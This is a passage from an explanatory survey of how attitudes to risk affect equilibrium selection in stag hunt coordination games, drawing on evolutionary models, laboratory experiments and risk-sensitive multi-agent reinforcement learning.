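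Their argument also shows how hare can lose. In prospect theory, people usually become less sensitive to each further unit of loss, so utility is convex below the reference point. Suppose hunters regard 4 as normal and feel a payoff of z as a loss of λ(4 − z)^α. Against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal, hare brings losses of 1 and 2, and stag brings losses of 0 and 4. Hare is better if

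1 + 2^α < 4^α,

which requires α to be above about 0.69. Below that, the village settles on stag. The degree of loss aversion, λ, cancels out. Sawa (2021), in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*, cites Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, and with those values the village still hunts hare.

Reference points can also shift as a population changes, since people get used to what they currently receive. Nax and Newton point out that this does not matter when all mistakes are equally likely, provided the same action stays risk-dominant. The number of mistakes needed to move between equilibria depends only on which action is better at each share of the population playing it, not on how much better. Sawa and Wu (2018), in *Reference-dependent preferences, super-dominance and stochastic stability*, likewise find that when all mistakes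 are equally likely, the super-dominant equilibrium is selected under any reference-dependent preferences. But under logit choice, they find that every game with such an equilibrium has some reference-dependent preferences for which it is not selected.

To illustrate with the game above, suppose players treat 2 as their reference point while fewer than a third of the population plays A, and 0 otherwise, with losses counting λ times as much as gains. In a population that plays B, the first player to try A by mistake falls from 2 to 1 and feels a loss of λ, so such mistakes become very rare as λ grows. Mistakes carry no such penalty in a population that plays A, because every payoff counts as a gain or as nothing. Under logit choice, the population settles on B once λ exceeds 10. This is more than four times Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, so in this game the exception requires extreme loss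 aversion as well as a convenient shift in the reference point. The entropic measure avoids the problem because it has no reference point.

### Two populations with different attitudes

Many games pair people in different roles, such as buyers and sellers, who may have different payoffs and attitudes to risk. Mohammadi and colleagues let each population have its own β. Mistakes in just one population can then end an equilibrium if enough of them occur to change the other population's best reply.

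In one of their examples, call the two populations villagers and visitors. Each villager meets a visitor and both choose A or B.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Villager plays A** | 7 | 1 |
| **Villager plays B** | 4 | 4 |
| **Visitor plays A** | 5 | 4 |
| **Visitor plays B** | 1 | 6 |

The villagers prefer to meet at A and the visitors at B. There are 100 of each, all risk-neutral. Visitors play A if more than a third of villagers do, and villagers play A if more than half of visitors do. It takes 34 mistakes by villagers to move the population from B to A, and 50 mistakes by visitors to move it from A to B, so everyone ends up at A. If the villagers become risk-averse, with β = −0.3, they play A only if at least about 71 percent of visitors do. It then takes only 29 mistakes by visitors to move the population from A to B, fewer than the 34 needed to move it back,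 so everyone ends up at B, where a villager is sure to get 4.

The villagers' switching point also depends on the visitors' attitude. It is about β = −0.60 if the visitors have β = −0.5, about −0.23 if they are risk-neutral and about 0.29 if they have β = 1. Cautious visitors like A because it never gives them less than 4, so the villagers can be fairly cautious and still get their preferred equilibrium.

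Simulations by Mohammadi and colleagues show the same shift, but they are weak evidence about the long run. Each started with half of each population at A and lasted 1,500 revisions, with an error probability of about 1 in 22,000, so most runs would have contained no errors. The simulations therefore show which equilibrium the populations reach first from an even split. In this setup, that equilibrium changes at the same β as the one selected in the long run.

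A super-dominant equilibrium is still stochastically stable for every pair of attitudes, with either kind of error, if both populations are large enough. Which equilibrium logit choice selects in other two-population games is an open problem. The state now has two dimensions, so there are many routes out of an equilibrium, and the losses along them differ. When all mistakes count equally, the easiest route has mistakes in only one population.

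### More than two actions

With more actions, Mohammadi and colleagues have results only for sufficiently strong attitudes to risk and for mistakes that do not depend on their cost. Their two conditions concern an action i that everyone might take:

- The equilibrium is strongly payoff-dominant if matching on i pays more than any other action can ever pay, by at least δ. It is then the long-run outcome for every β above (log 2)/δ.
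- The equilibrium is strongly maximin if the worst payoff from i is higher, by at least δ, than anything another action can get against i. It is then the long-run outcome for every β below −(log 2)/δ.

Both results again require a large enough population. If every action is the unique best reply to itself, strong payoff dominance is the same as ordinary payoff dominance.

The proof of the first result starts from a population in which half play i. For a positive β, i scores at least its matched payoff minus (log 2)/β, and every other action scores at most that matched payoff minus δ. If β is above (log 2)/δ, i is strictly the best reply, even when slightly fewer than half play it. So leaving the equilibrium in which everyone plays i requires mistakes by more than half the population, while reaching it from anywhere else requires mistakes by fewer than half.

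These bounds are conservative in the stag hunt. Matching on stag pays 1 more than hare ever does, so the theorem guarantees that stag is selected for β above 0.69. Hare always pays at least 2 and stag pays 0 against hare, so the theorem guarantees that hare is selected for β below −0.35. The selected equilibrium actually switches at β = 0.28, between these bounds. In a four-action example, one action pays 10 when matched but 0 or −10 otherwise, while another always pays at least 2. The theorem selects the first for β above 0.23 and the second for β below −0.35, but doesn't determine which equilibrium is selected between those values.

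### A village with mixed attitudes

All these results assume that everyone in a population has the same β. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies populations with two groups, which can settle into a state where each group takes a different action.

Suppose 70 of the 100 hunters have β = 1 and hunt stag if more than 29 percent of the village does. The other 30 have β = −1 and need 89 percent. If the first group hunts stag and the second hunts hare, 70 percent of the village hunts stag, so nobody wants to change. The mistakes needed to move between the three equilibria are as follows:

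| From | To | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All hare | Split | 29 |
| Split | All hare | 42 |
| All stag | Split | 11 |
| Split | All stag | 20 |

Entering the split is easier than leaving it in either direction, so the village spends almost all its time there. The average payoff is then about 2.65, less than the 3 everyone would get if they all hunted hare.

In general, let τ₁ and τ₂ be the lower and higher thresholds, and p the share of the population with the lower one. The split is the only stochastically stable state in large populations if p lies between 2τ₁ and 2τ₂ − 1. Such a p exists only if the thresholds differ by more than one half. Here they differ by 0.60, so the split prevails if the risk-seeking group makes up between 58 and 78 percent of the village. Using an average β for the whole village would rule out the split, because a village with a single β has only the two uniform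 outcomes.

### How long the selection takes

Stochastic stability describes behavior in the very long run, which a population may never reach. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites Glenn Ellison's observation that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population between equilibria. Suppose risk-neutral hunters all start out hunting stag, each revises that choice about once a day, and 10 percent of revisions are errors. Ten hunters take an average of 34 days to make the four mistakes needed to reach the threshold. A hundred hunters need 40 mistakes, which take an average of about 37 billion years.

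The wait is shorter if the population can stop at intermediate states, because the mistakes then don't all have to happen in one run. The split in the mixed village is one such state. A village with a single β has no such state between all hare and all stag, so the wait there grows exponentially with the number of hunters.

For a large village, the starting point therefore matters more than which equilibrium is stochastically stable. If 70 of 100 risk-neutral hunters start out hunting stag, the rest will soon join them, and the village will go on hunting stag for longer than anyone could observe, even though hare is the stochastically stable equilibrium. Attitudes to risk still affect the outcome, because they determine how many hunters must start with stag for the rest to join them. With β = −1, that number is 90, so a village that starts with 70 stag hunters soon turns to hare.

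## Checking the predictions against how people play

In the models so far, cautious hunters need more confidence in each other before they hunt stag, so cautious groups should hunt hare more often. Experiments support only part of this prediction. The range of beliefs at which stag is the better choice predicts play fairly well, but people's measured attitudes to risk predict it in only some experiments. People's expectations of each other usually explain more than their attitudes to risk do.

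### The range of beliefs that supports stag

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled the data from eight earlier experiments, in which 970 people played stag hunts against changing partners without talking first. For each version of the game, they calculated the share of beliefs that supports stag (40 percent in the running example). Among versions with the same risk-dominant action, people chose stag about 18 percentage points more often by the eighth round when this share was 10 points larger. In the first round, the difference was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

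Risk dominance alone predicted play poorly. In games where hare was risk-dominant, by the eighth round nobody in some groups was hunting stag, while everybody in others was.

In most of the earlier games, between 20 and 33 percent of beliefs supported stag, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. Seventy Brown University students played sixteen stag hunts at once in each of 15 periods, with a new partner every period. In every game, players got 90 points each if both hunted stag and 60 each if both hunted hare. The other two payoffs varied between games. At the end, the computer picked one game from one period, and players earned 35 cents for each point they had scored in it. The table shows six of the sixteen games.

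| Stag pays (if the other hunts stag or hare) | Hare pays (if the other hunts stag or hare) | Beliefs supporting stag | Chose stag, period 1 | Chose stag, period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 10 | 85 or 60 | 9% | 40% | 9% |
| 90 or 40 | 85 or 60 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 90 or 20 | 65 or 60 | 38% | 47% | 20% |
| 90 or 20 | 45 or 60 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 90 or 30 | 45 or 60 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 90 or 40 | 25 or 60 | 76% | 84% | 97% |

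By the last period, most players took the risk-dominant action in 14 of the 16 games. A larger share of beliefs supporting stag made stag much more common when that share was above one half, but made little difference when it was below.

Another 134 students played a single game in each period, either the third or the fifth in the table, and hunted stag much more often than the students who faced all sixteen games. In the third game, stag became more common with experience, although hare is risk-dominant there. Adding three more actions to these games did not remove the difference, so the number of options in a game probably does not explain it. Neighbouring games may have had some influence, since in the first period players hunted stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen were more favourable to stag.

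### Paying players in lottery tickets

These calculations assume risk-neutral players. To check whether that matters, Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students by a method that Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf introduced in 1979. Points in this version are chances of winning a single prize. A player with X points wins 35 dollars with a probability of X percent, and otherwise gets nothing. For a player with utility function u, X points are worth

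(X/100)u(35) + (1 − X/100)u(0).

This is a straight line in X, so the player should maximise the average number of points, however concave u is.

Suppose the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 in the running example are replaced with lottery tickets that have a 100, 75, 50 and 0 percent chance of winning a prize. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, a stag hunter wins the prize with probability p and a hare hunter wins it with probability 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.6. A player with square-root utility will therefore hunt stag if they believe p is above 0.6, whereas with money payoffs they would have to believe it is above about 0.75.

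The method also works for many players who violate expected utility. When there are only two possible results, a higher chance of the prize is first-order dominant, so anyone who respects dominance prefers it. But this works only if players combine their doubts about the partner and the draw for the prize into one probability. Someone who treats them as separate risks could still be cautious.

If risk aversion had been keeping people from hunting stag, tickets should have made stag more common, but they did not. The rates under the two methods differed significantly in three of the sixteen games in period 1 and in none by period 15. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk attitudes do not affect behaviour in stag hunts.

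This conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimated average difference was 1 percentage point in period 1, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and zero in period 15, with a margin of about 25. Square-root utility would raise the threshold belief by less than 10 points in each of the sixteen games. A large effect of risk aversion in early play is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

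### Changing the payoffs but not the threshold

Suppose both actions in the running example pay 1 more whenever the other player hunts stag. Stag then pays 5 or 0, and hare always pays 3. The risk-neutral threshold is still 0.6, but the stag equilibrium now pays 2 more than the hare equilibrium instead of 1 more. If more people then hunt stag, risk aversion can't be the reason, because the threshold under square-root utility rises slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. People may expect the larger reward to attract others, or they may care about their partner's payoff.

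*To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) used measures of payoff dominance and risk dominance that vary independently. Players chose from lists of games without feedback and stated their beliefs about what others would do. Both kinds of dominance affected choices. Differences in players' beliefs could explain their responses to risk dominance and most of their responses to payoff dominance. Some choices did not maximise the average payoff given the player's beliefs. Jagau attributes these choices to a minor influence of either concern for others or the assumption that others think alike.

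Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, cites two games from an experiment by Kendall that have the same threshold, about 0.54. In one, the hare equilibrium pays almost as much as the stag equilibrium, and the share of players choosing stag fell from 64 percent in the first round to 50 percent in the 75th. In the other, the stag equilibrium pays far more, and the share rose from 81 to 88 percent. Only four groups played each game, and in the first game almost all of one group ended up choosing hare, while all of another chose stag.

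Silva proposes a criterion called relative salience, which weighs the attraction of stag's higher payoff against the greater risk of choosing it. Rescale the payoffs so that a successful stag hunt pays 1 and a failed one pays 0. Let a be the payoff when both hunt hare and b the payoff to a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag. Relative salience is then

[e/(e + e^a)] / [e^a/(e^a + e^(1−b))],

and values above 1 favour stag. This amounts to comparing two differences. One is how much more the stag equilibrium pays than the hare equilibrium. The other is how much more a player loses by leaving the hare equilibrium alone than by leaving the stag equilibrium alone. In the running example these are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 2 = 1, so relative salience is exactly 1 and favours neither action.

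Silva tested the criterion on ten experiments, with 33 games and about 2,500 players. An increase of 0.01 in relative salience was associated with an increase in the chance of choosing stag of 0.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.8 points in the last. When Silva included all the rival criteria together, relative salience was still a significant predictor in the last round but not in the first.

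In games where one action was at least 5 percent more salient than the other, Silva's model correctly classified 91 percent of final hare choices but only 41 percent of final stag choices. Its overall rate was 73 percent, compared with about 64 percent for predicting hare every time. The criterion allows for differences in individual tastes but does not measure them, so its success is not evidence that risk-averse people play differently.

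### Ten rounds with the same partner

Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2011), in *Patience and coordination in the repeated stag hunt*, measured individual differences. Their 167 participants at George Mason University each played ten rounds with one partner. Stag paid 75 cents if both chose it and nothing otherwise, and hare always paid 50 cents. The participants also made 20 choices between lotteries, chose between 10 dollars the next day and a larger sum a week later, and took a standard intelligence test with 60 visual puzzles.

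The lottery choices implied a utility function of about x^0.63 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in the exponent. In a single round, someone one standard deviation more cautious than average would need to believe the other player had at least a 0.85 chance of hunting stag before doing the same, while someone one standard deviation less cautious would need 0.71. Yet a one-standard-deviation increase in willingness to take risks raised the chance of choosing stag by only about 3 percentage points, and by less than 1 point after adjusting for other traits. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Cognitive ability also made no detectable difference.

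The design may explain why the experiment found no effect of risk aversion. After each round, players learned only what they had earned, so they could tell what their partner had done only if they had hunted stag. Trying stag in the first round cost 50 cents if it failed, but if it led the pair to settle on stag, it could earn an extra 25 cents in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 2.25 dollars in total. Even a fairly cautious player might think that worth trying. In an earlier three-round experiment, Al-Ubaydli had found that risk-averse people chose stag less often, but that analysis did not adjust for other traits.

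Patience did matter, mainly at the level of the pair. When both partners were one standard deviation more patient, they were 15 percentage points more likely to hunt stag together in a given round, and they earned a combined $1.20 more over the ten rounds. Patient players chose stag only slightly more often than others, but they changed their action less often, which made them easier to coordinate with. The ten rounds took place in one short session, so a preference for getting money sooner can hardly have affected play directly. The patience test may instead have measured a more general tendency to persist.

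### Avoiding losses

A player who cares only about the worst case should always choose hare in these games, but in most of them many people choose stag, at least at first. A narrower concern with bad outcomes, called loss avoidance, may still influence them. It means avoiding an action that is certain to lose money when another might gain some, and expecting others to avoid it too.

Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, gave Czech students several stag hunts on one sheet of paper. Four of the games had a threshold belief of 0.57 and differed only in whether the experimenters had tripled the payoffs or subtracted a constant. The payoffs were in Czech koruna, about 30 to the dollar.

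| Version | Stag pays | Hare pays | Chose stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 or 10 | 50 | 48.0% |
| Original minus 60 | 20 or −50 | −10 | 58.2% |
| Tripled | 240 or 30 | 150 | 47.5% |
| Tripled minus 180 | 60 or −150 | −30 | 47.5% |

Subtracting 60 from every payoff made hare a certain loss and raised the share choosing stag by 10 percentage points. Subtracting a constant does not change CARA players' choices. Players who only count losses more heavily than gains should have become more cautious. If losses count 2.25 times as much, for example, the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.68. The increase therefore fits better with a change in what people expected others to do, which is how loss avoidance is meant to work.

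The effect disappeared when the possible loss from stag grew to 150. Rydval and Ortmann suggest that fear of this large loss cancelled out the wish to avoid a guaranteed loss. Around 70 percent of students chose the same action in both games of any pair compared, so only a minority showed the effect.

In *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2008) had people play repeatedly, using three stag hunts that differed only by a constant added to every payoff. They tested whether people avoid an action that is certain to lose, and whether they avoid one that could lose when another is sure to gain. Differences between the three games were hard to detect in the first round but grew over time, and the significant ones were in the predicted direction. A small initial difference can grow in this way if players respond to what their earlier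 partners did.

### Taste for risk or belief about the other player

A player may choose hare out of caution or because they doubt that the other player will choose stag. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to measure attitudes to risk in choices that involve no other player, and either measure beliefs separately or infer them from the game.

Neumann and Vogt measured both beliefs and risk attitudes in 36 participants in Magdeburg. The 21 who chose the payoff-dominant action had a median belief of 0.8 that their partner would choose it too. Among the 15 who chose the other action, the median was 0.3. In the lotteries, the two groups switched from the risky to the safe option at nearly the same point, at a median chance of 0.7 and 0.75 respectively. Beliefs therefore predicted which action participants chose, but risk attitudes did not.

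But risk attitudes hardly varied in this sample, which makes an effect of risk aversion hard to detect. When the chance of the high prize was 80 percent, 29 of the 36 participants took the risky lottery, and when it was 60 percent, only one did. The participants also stated their beliefs after choosing, and 31 of them predicted that their partner had made the same choice. Some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice.

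A larger experiment did find that attitudes to risk predict play. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, studied 260 people in Frankfurt, Barcelona and Cologne. In one list of ten choices, participants chose between a sure amount, from 1.50 to 15 euros, and a lottery that paid 15 euros with probability 2/3. In three other lists, the alternative to the sure amount paid 15 euros only if enough members of the participant's group also chose it. In Cologne, the amounts were 60 percent lower. Participants learned no results until the end, so they could not take a risk just to gain information.

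People who took the lottery more often also relied on their group more often. For each additional lottery choice, they made 0.55 more risky choices per coordination list in Frankfurt, 1.18 more in Barcelona and 0.38 more in Cologne. All three results were statistically significant. Part of the link could come from the lists' similar layout, since someone who tends to switch late in one list may do so in another, whatever the source of the risk.

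The comparison also gives an estimate of participants' beliefs. Suppose someone values the lottery at 7.50 euros and a coordination game at 4.50. If this person were risk-neutral, the 4.50 would imply a 30 percent chance that the group succeeds. But this person is risk-averse, and a utility function of x^0.585 fits the lottery choice, so the implied chance is (4.5/15)^0.585, or about 49 percent. By this method, most participants were too pessimistic when success required a third of the other members to join in and too optimistic when it required two thirds or all of them.

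Play also differed greatly between cities. In one game, the risky choice won a prize only if at least five of the seven group members made it, while the safe choice paid half the prize. From participants' choices, Heinemann and colleagues calculated that a random group would succeed 13 percent of the time in Frankfurt, 68 percent in Cologne and 83 percent in Barcelona. Participants in Barcelona and Cologne also took more risks in the lottery, so beliefs about what others would do may not explain the whole difference.

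Attitudes to risk also helped predict play in a market experiment, *Risk aversion and equilibrium selection in a vertical contracting setting*. In this market, a supplier makes secret offers to competing retailers, so each retailer has to guess what its rival was offered. An earlier criterion selects among equilibria based on the set of beliefs that supports each one. The experimenters extended it to risk-averse retailers, whose risk aversion changes the size of these sets, much as it changes the range of beliefs that supports stag. The extended criterion predicted play better, especially for moderately to extremely risk-averse retailers.

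People can treat a risk differently when it comes from another person, so measuring their risk attitudes and beliefs may miss something. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* with 228 participants in Berlin. Their stag hunt pays five times the amounts in the running example, plus 5 euros, so stag pays 25 or 5 euros and hare pays 15 or 20. Participants stated the lowest sure payment they would accept in place of each action, and in place of lotteries with the same payoffs and either known or unknown probabilities. They also estimated how many of ten other participants would choose each action.

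The median participant neither liked nor disliked depending on another person as such. But in the stag hunt, most tended to give the outcome they hoped for less weight than their stated beliefs implied, and in a market-entry game, where players do better by choosing different actions, most tended to give it more. A risk-neutral stag hunter who thinks the partner will help with probability 0.65 but gives that outcome a weight of only 0.55 would value stag at 16 euros instead of 18. A researcher could not detect this difference from the hunter's lottery choices and stated belief.

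## Choosing risk attitudes for agents that learn together

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its attitude to risk, whereas people bring their own to a game. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act repeatedly, observe their rewards and shift towards the actions that have scored well. The designer chooses the valuation used to score the actions. When a game has several equilibria, this choice affects which one the agents reach, and researchers have argued for both risk-seeking and risk-averse agents.

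### Why learners settle for hare

Suppose two agents learn to play the stag hunt and start by choosing at random. Against a random partner, stag's average payoff is 2 and hare's is 2.5, so both agents shift towards hare. Each then becomes a worse partner for a stag hunter, and stag's average falls further. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. An action that does well only when both agents take it gets a low score, because the learner averages over everything its partner does while the partner is still unskilled.

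A risk-seeking valuation can reverse the comparison. Under the entropic measure with β = 0.5, stag is worth 2.87 against a random partner and hare 2.56, so both agents shift towards stag. The preference switches at β ≈ 0.28, the same value as in the long-run model of Mohammadi and colleagues, because both results depend on whether the threshold belief is below one half. When the threshold is exactly one half, neither action starts with an advantage. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) used a stag hunt with this threshold, and most of its pairings reached stag, although some of the learners valued payoffs by prospect theory.

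### Optimism as a valuation

Early remedies were rules of thumb. Hysteretic learners take smaller steps after bad results than after good ones, and lenient learners overlook many early failures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace these rules with an optimistic value function. The agent imagines that everyone might behave better than they do now, and pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the imagined behaviour and the actual one. For outcomes with payoffs xᵢ and actual probabilities pᵢ, the optimistic value is the largest value of

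Σ qᵢxᵢ − (1/β) Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

over all imagined probabilities qᵢ. The second sum is the KL divergence, and a larger β makes imagining cheaper.

Raising qᵢ slightly changes this expression at the rate xᵢ − (1/β)[log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1]. At the best q, this rate must be the same for every outcome, since otherwise moving probability from one outcome to another would help. The best qᵢ is therefore proportional to pᵢe^(βxᵢ), and substituting it back gives

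(1/β) log Σ pᵢe^(βxᵢ).

This is the entropic measure with a positive β. In the example above, the agent evaluates the stag hunt as if its chance of success were 0.88 instead of 0.5.

In a task with many steps, the agent repeats this calculation at each step, using long-run rewards as the payoffs. The optimism fades as the agents' behaviour becomes deterministic. Once everyone's behaviour is fully deterministic, any imagined departure from it carries an infinite penalty, so the optimistic value equals the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the deterministic outcomes at which learning can stop are exactly the deterministic Nash equilibria of the original game. Optimism can therefore change which of these equilibria the agents reach, but it does not add new ones.

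The first test is a small game in which two agents move around a ring of four positions and share every reward. The best outcome is for both to stay at position 2, but if one of them slips to a neighbouring position, they lose 10. Both staying at position 4 is a safer equilibrium with a lower reward. Risk-neutral learners spent most of their time at position 4, while optimistic learners spent most of theirs at position 2. In this test, the agents calculated values exactly instead of estimating them from experience.

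In the second test, two agents learned from experience to keep a ball in the middle of a table by tilting it together. The results table covers ten runs.

| Method | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The best optimistic agents beat the risk-neutral ones by only about 1 percent, and with ten runs a gap of that size could be chance. Their results were also much steadier, which is less likely to be chance. The method that learns from experience assumes that the environment itself is not random. An agent that averages e^(βx) over its experience cannot tell a helpful partner from good luck, so in a random environment it would also come to prefer risky actions.

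### Keeping cooperation once it starts

Optimistic learners find cooperation easily but can lose it when a partner becomes erratic. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) call this the Optimist's Hangover in *The Price of Paranoia*. Making the agents risk-averse about their payoffs does not help, because each agent must then think its partner is more likely to choose stag before it will choose stag itself.

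Ganguly and colleagues make the learning cautious instead. Each agent keeps a running estimate p of how often its partner hunts stag, and multiplies every learning step by

1/(1 + cp(1 − p)),

where c sets the degree of caution. With c = 4, the agent takes full steps when its partner is completely predictable and half steps when p is 0.5. Agents trained this way went on cooperating almost all the time under heavy partner noise that made risk-neutral agents give up, though they failed when partners changed too quickly. A shorter step still points in the same direction, so the method should help most with disturbances that pass.

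### Risk aversion and imperfect choice

The case for risk aversion starts from a different problem. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium in every game, even with two players, so learners may circle forever without settling. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, propose a different target, the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Each agent in it has two features:

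- It is risk-averse about its partner's behaviour. It imagines an adversary who shifts the partner's probabilities in the worst direction, at a price of 1/τ times the distance moved. If KL divergence measures the distance, the steps above, with signs reversed, give the entropic measure with β = −τ.
- It chooses imperfectly. A second term, with weight η, rewards it for randomising, so it takes better actions more often but not always.

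With τ = 1, an agent whose partner hunts stag 80 percent of the time values hunting stag at 1.54, less than half the mean payoff of 3.2. As under Metzger and Rieger's rule, the agent treats only its partner's randomness as risk, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

Risk aversion alone does not make equilibria easy to compute, and the amount of randomising that would do so alone depends on the payoffs. The combination works for reasons that are easier to see if the two adversaries are treated as extra players. Each adversary loses whatever its agent gains from the payoffs, so the payoffs cancel out of the test for a single equilibrium. The two real agents then affect each other only through the distance penalties, which weaken as τ grows. The reward for randomising pulls each agent towards a single answer, and this pull strengthens as η grows.

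Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, work out how strong the pull must be. For two common pairs of penalties, it is enough that some positive weights λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy

4η₁τ₂ > λ₂/λ₁ and 4η₂τ₁ > λ₁/λ₂.

Multiplying the two inequalities removes the weights and leaves 16η₁η₂τ₁τ₂ > 1. This condition does not depend on the payoffs, so a designer can meet it without knowing the game.

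One of the two pairs combines the entropic measure with a reward of η[log x + log(1 − x)] for hunting stag with probability x. In the stag hunt with η = 0.1, risk-neutral agents have three equilibria, in which each hunts stag about 95, 62 or 3 percent of the time. With τ = 3, the condition holds (16 × 0.1² × 3² = 1.44), and the only equilibrium has each agent hunting stag about 7 percent of the time. The designer no longer has to select an equilibrium, but the average payoff is about 2.7, compared with 3.7 in the best of the three risk-neutral equilibria.

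Mazumdar and colleagues also report that values of τ and η in the computable range reproduce average human play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 percent. This is weak evidence about how people think, because the games were all versions of matching pennies, each with only two frequencies to fit, and the model has four adjustable parameters.

### What the convergence proof adds

In tasks with many steps, agents must also learn the long-run value of each situation. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025), also by Zhang and Mazumdar, presents a method that converges to the risk-averse equilibrium but needs a separate routine to solve the game at every step. Their 2026 paper removes that routine. Its agents make large updates to their behaviour and small updates to their value estimates, the reverse of the usual practice. Zhang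 and Mazumdar prove that this method converges if the agents keep exploring and, for the pair of penalties used above, if they discount future rewards heavily enough.

In the experiments, risk aversion mostly made learning steadier. In a grid game where each agent can cooperate or exploit the other, ten risk-averse runs followed similar paths, while ten risk-neutral runs diverged and some may never have settled. In a chasing game, two risk-averse pursuers averaged a reward of 36.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two standard methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, averaged 35.5 and 30.2, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 9.5. The risk-neutral version of the new algorithm ended with similar rewards to the risk-averse one but was less consistent. Some of these experiments did not meet the theorem's condition, so they show that mild risk aversion can help in practice but do not test the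 proof.

### Guarding against partners close to the expected one

An agent can also guard against small deviations from the strategy it expects its partner to play. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the strategically robust equilibrium, in which each agent maximises its worst average payoff over all partner strategies within a distance r of the partner's equilibrium strategy. With r = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with a large enough r it is maximin play. Strategically robust equilibria exist whenever Nash equilibria do and are no harder to compute.

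With two actions, r is the largest change in the partner's probabilities that the agent guards against. In the stag hunt, an agent that expects its partner to hunt stag guards against the probability of this being as low as 1 − r. Stag is then worth 4(1 − r) and hare 2 + r, so the stag equilibrium survives only if r is at most 0.4. The hare equilibrium survives for r up to 0.6. Rothe's model gave the same limits for players who doubt each other's rationality.

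In other games, a moderate r leads to an outcome that occurs under neither Nash nor maximin play. Lanzetti and colleagues describe a self-driving car approaching a family at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses, the car loses 50 and the family loses 100. Under maximin, the car stops and the family waits. For r between 0.11 and 0.65, the only robust equilibrium is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. Slowing down has a higher average payoff for the car than maintaining speed even if only 3 percent of families cross.

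Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that this idea is a special case of risk aversion with an imagined adversary, in which the adversary can move freely within distance r but not beyond it.

### When caution makes agents do more

In the stag hunt, doubt about a partner makes an agent contribute less. As in the whistleblowing game, it has the opposite effect when one agent's effort can replace the other's. Lanzetti and colleagues give an example where two agents each get 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. A contributor is sure of 0.6. An agent that does not contribute gets 1 with the probability p that the other does, but a robust agent counts only p − r. In the symmetric equilibrium, p is therefore 0.6 + r, and each agent's actual average payoff is

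0.6p + (1 − p)p = p(1.6 − p).

This rises from 0.60 at r = 0 to 0.64 at r = 0.2, then falls. Each agent relies less on the other, and both gain.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that risk aversion raises the shared reward in a broad class of such games. In the paper's example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each robot's effort reduces its own reward. Risk-neutral robots each supply a third of the push needed, so the object stops short. With τη = 1, each supplies 0.4 of it, which is the best level for the pair once effort is taken into account. Greater risk aversion moves the object closer to the target, but the extra effort outweighs the benefit.

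They also prove that in two-player games with a shared reward and private costs, strong enough risk aversion removes free-riding, where one agent leaves the work to the other. This does not guarantee a good outcome, because it does not rule out both agents doing nothing.

### Choosing between optimism and caution

Optimism is most useful when agents share a reward and train together, because a partner with the same goal has good reason to give the help an optimistic agent hopes for. Optimism can be dangerous when interests conflict. A very optimistic car would maintain its speed because the family might wait, and an equally optimistic family would cross because the car might stop.

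Sharing a reward is not enough if the agent will later meet strangers. Gonzales and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a stag hunt played on a grid, where hare always paid 2 and a successful stag hunt paid 4. The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and earned about 20. When one partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of its learned one, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the hare hunters kept most of theirs. But these results are shares of each pair's original return, and a stag pair would have to lose two thirds of its return to do as badly as a hare pair. (The paper's formula and its experiments disagree about which values of its risk parameter mean more caution. This account follows the experiments.)

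Caution reduced returns less in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Moderately risk-averse agents earned about as much as the others with their usual partners. When a partner misbehaved 30 percent of the time, the moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40 percent. When they were paired with strangers trained to play Nash equilibria, the moderately risk-averse agents earned up to three times as much as those strangers, but that comparison does not show whether the pair did better overall.

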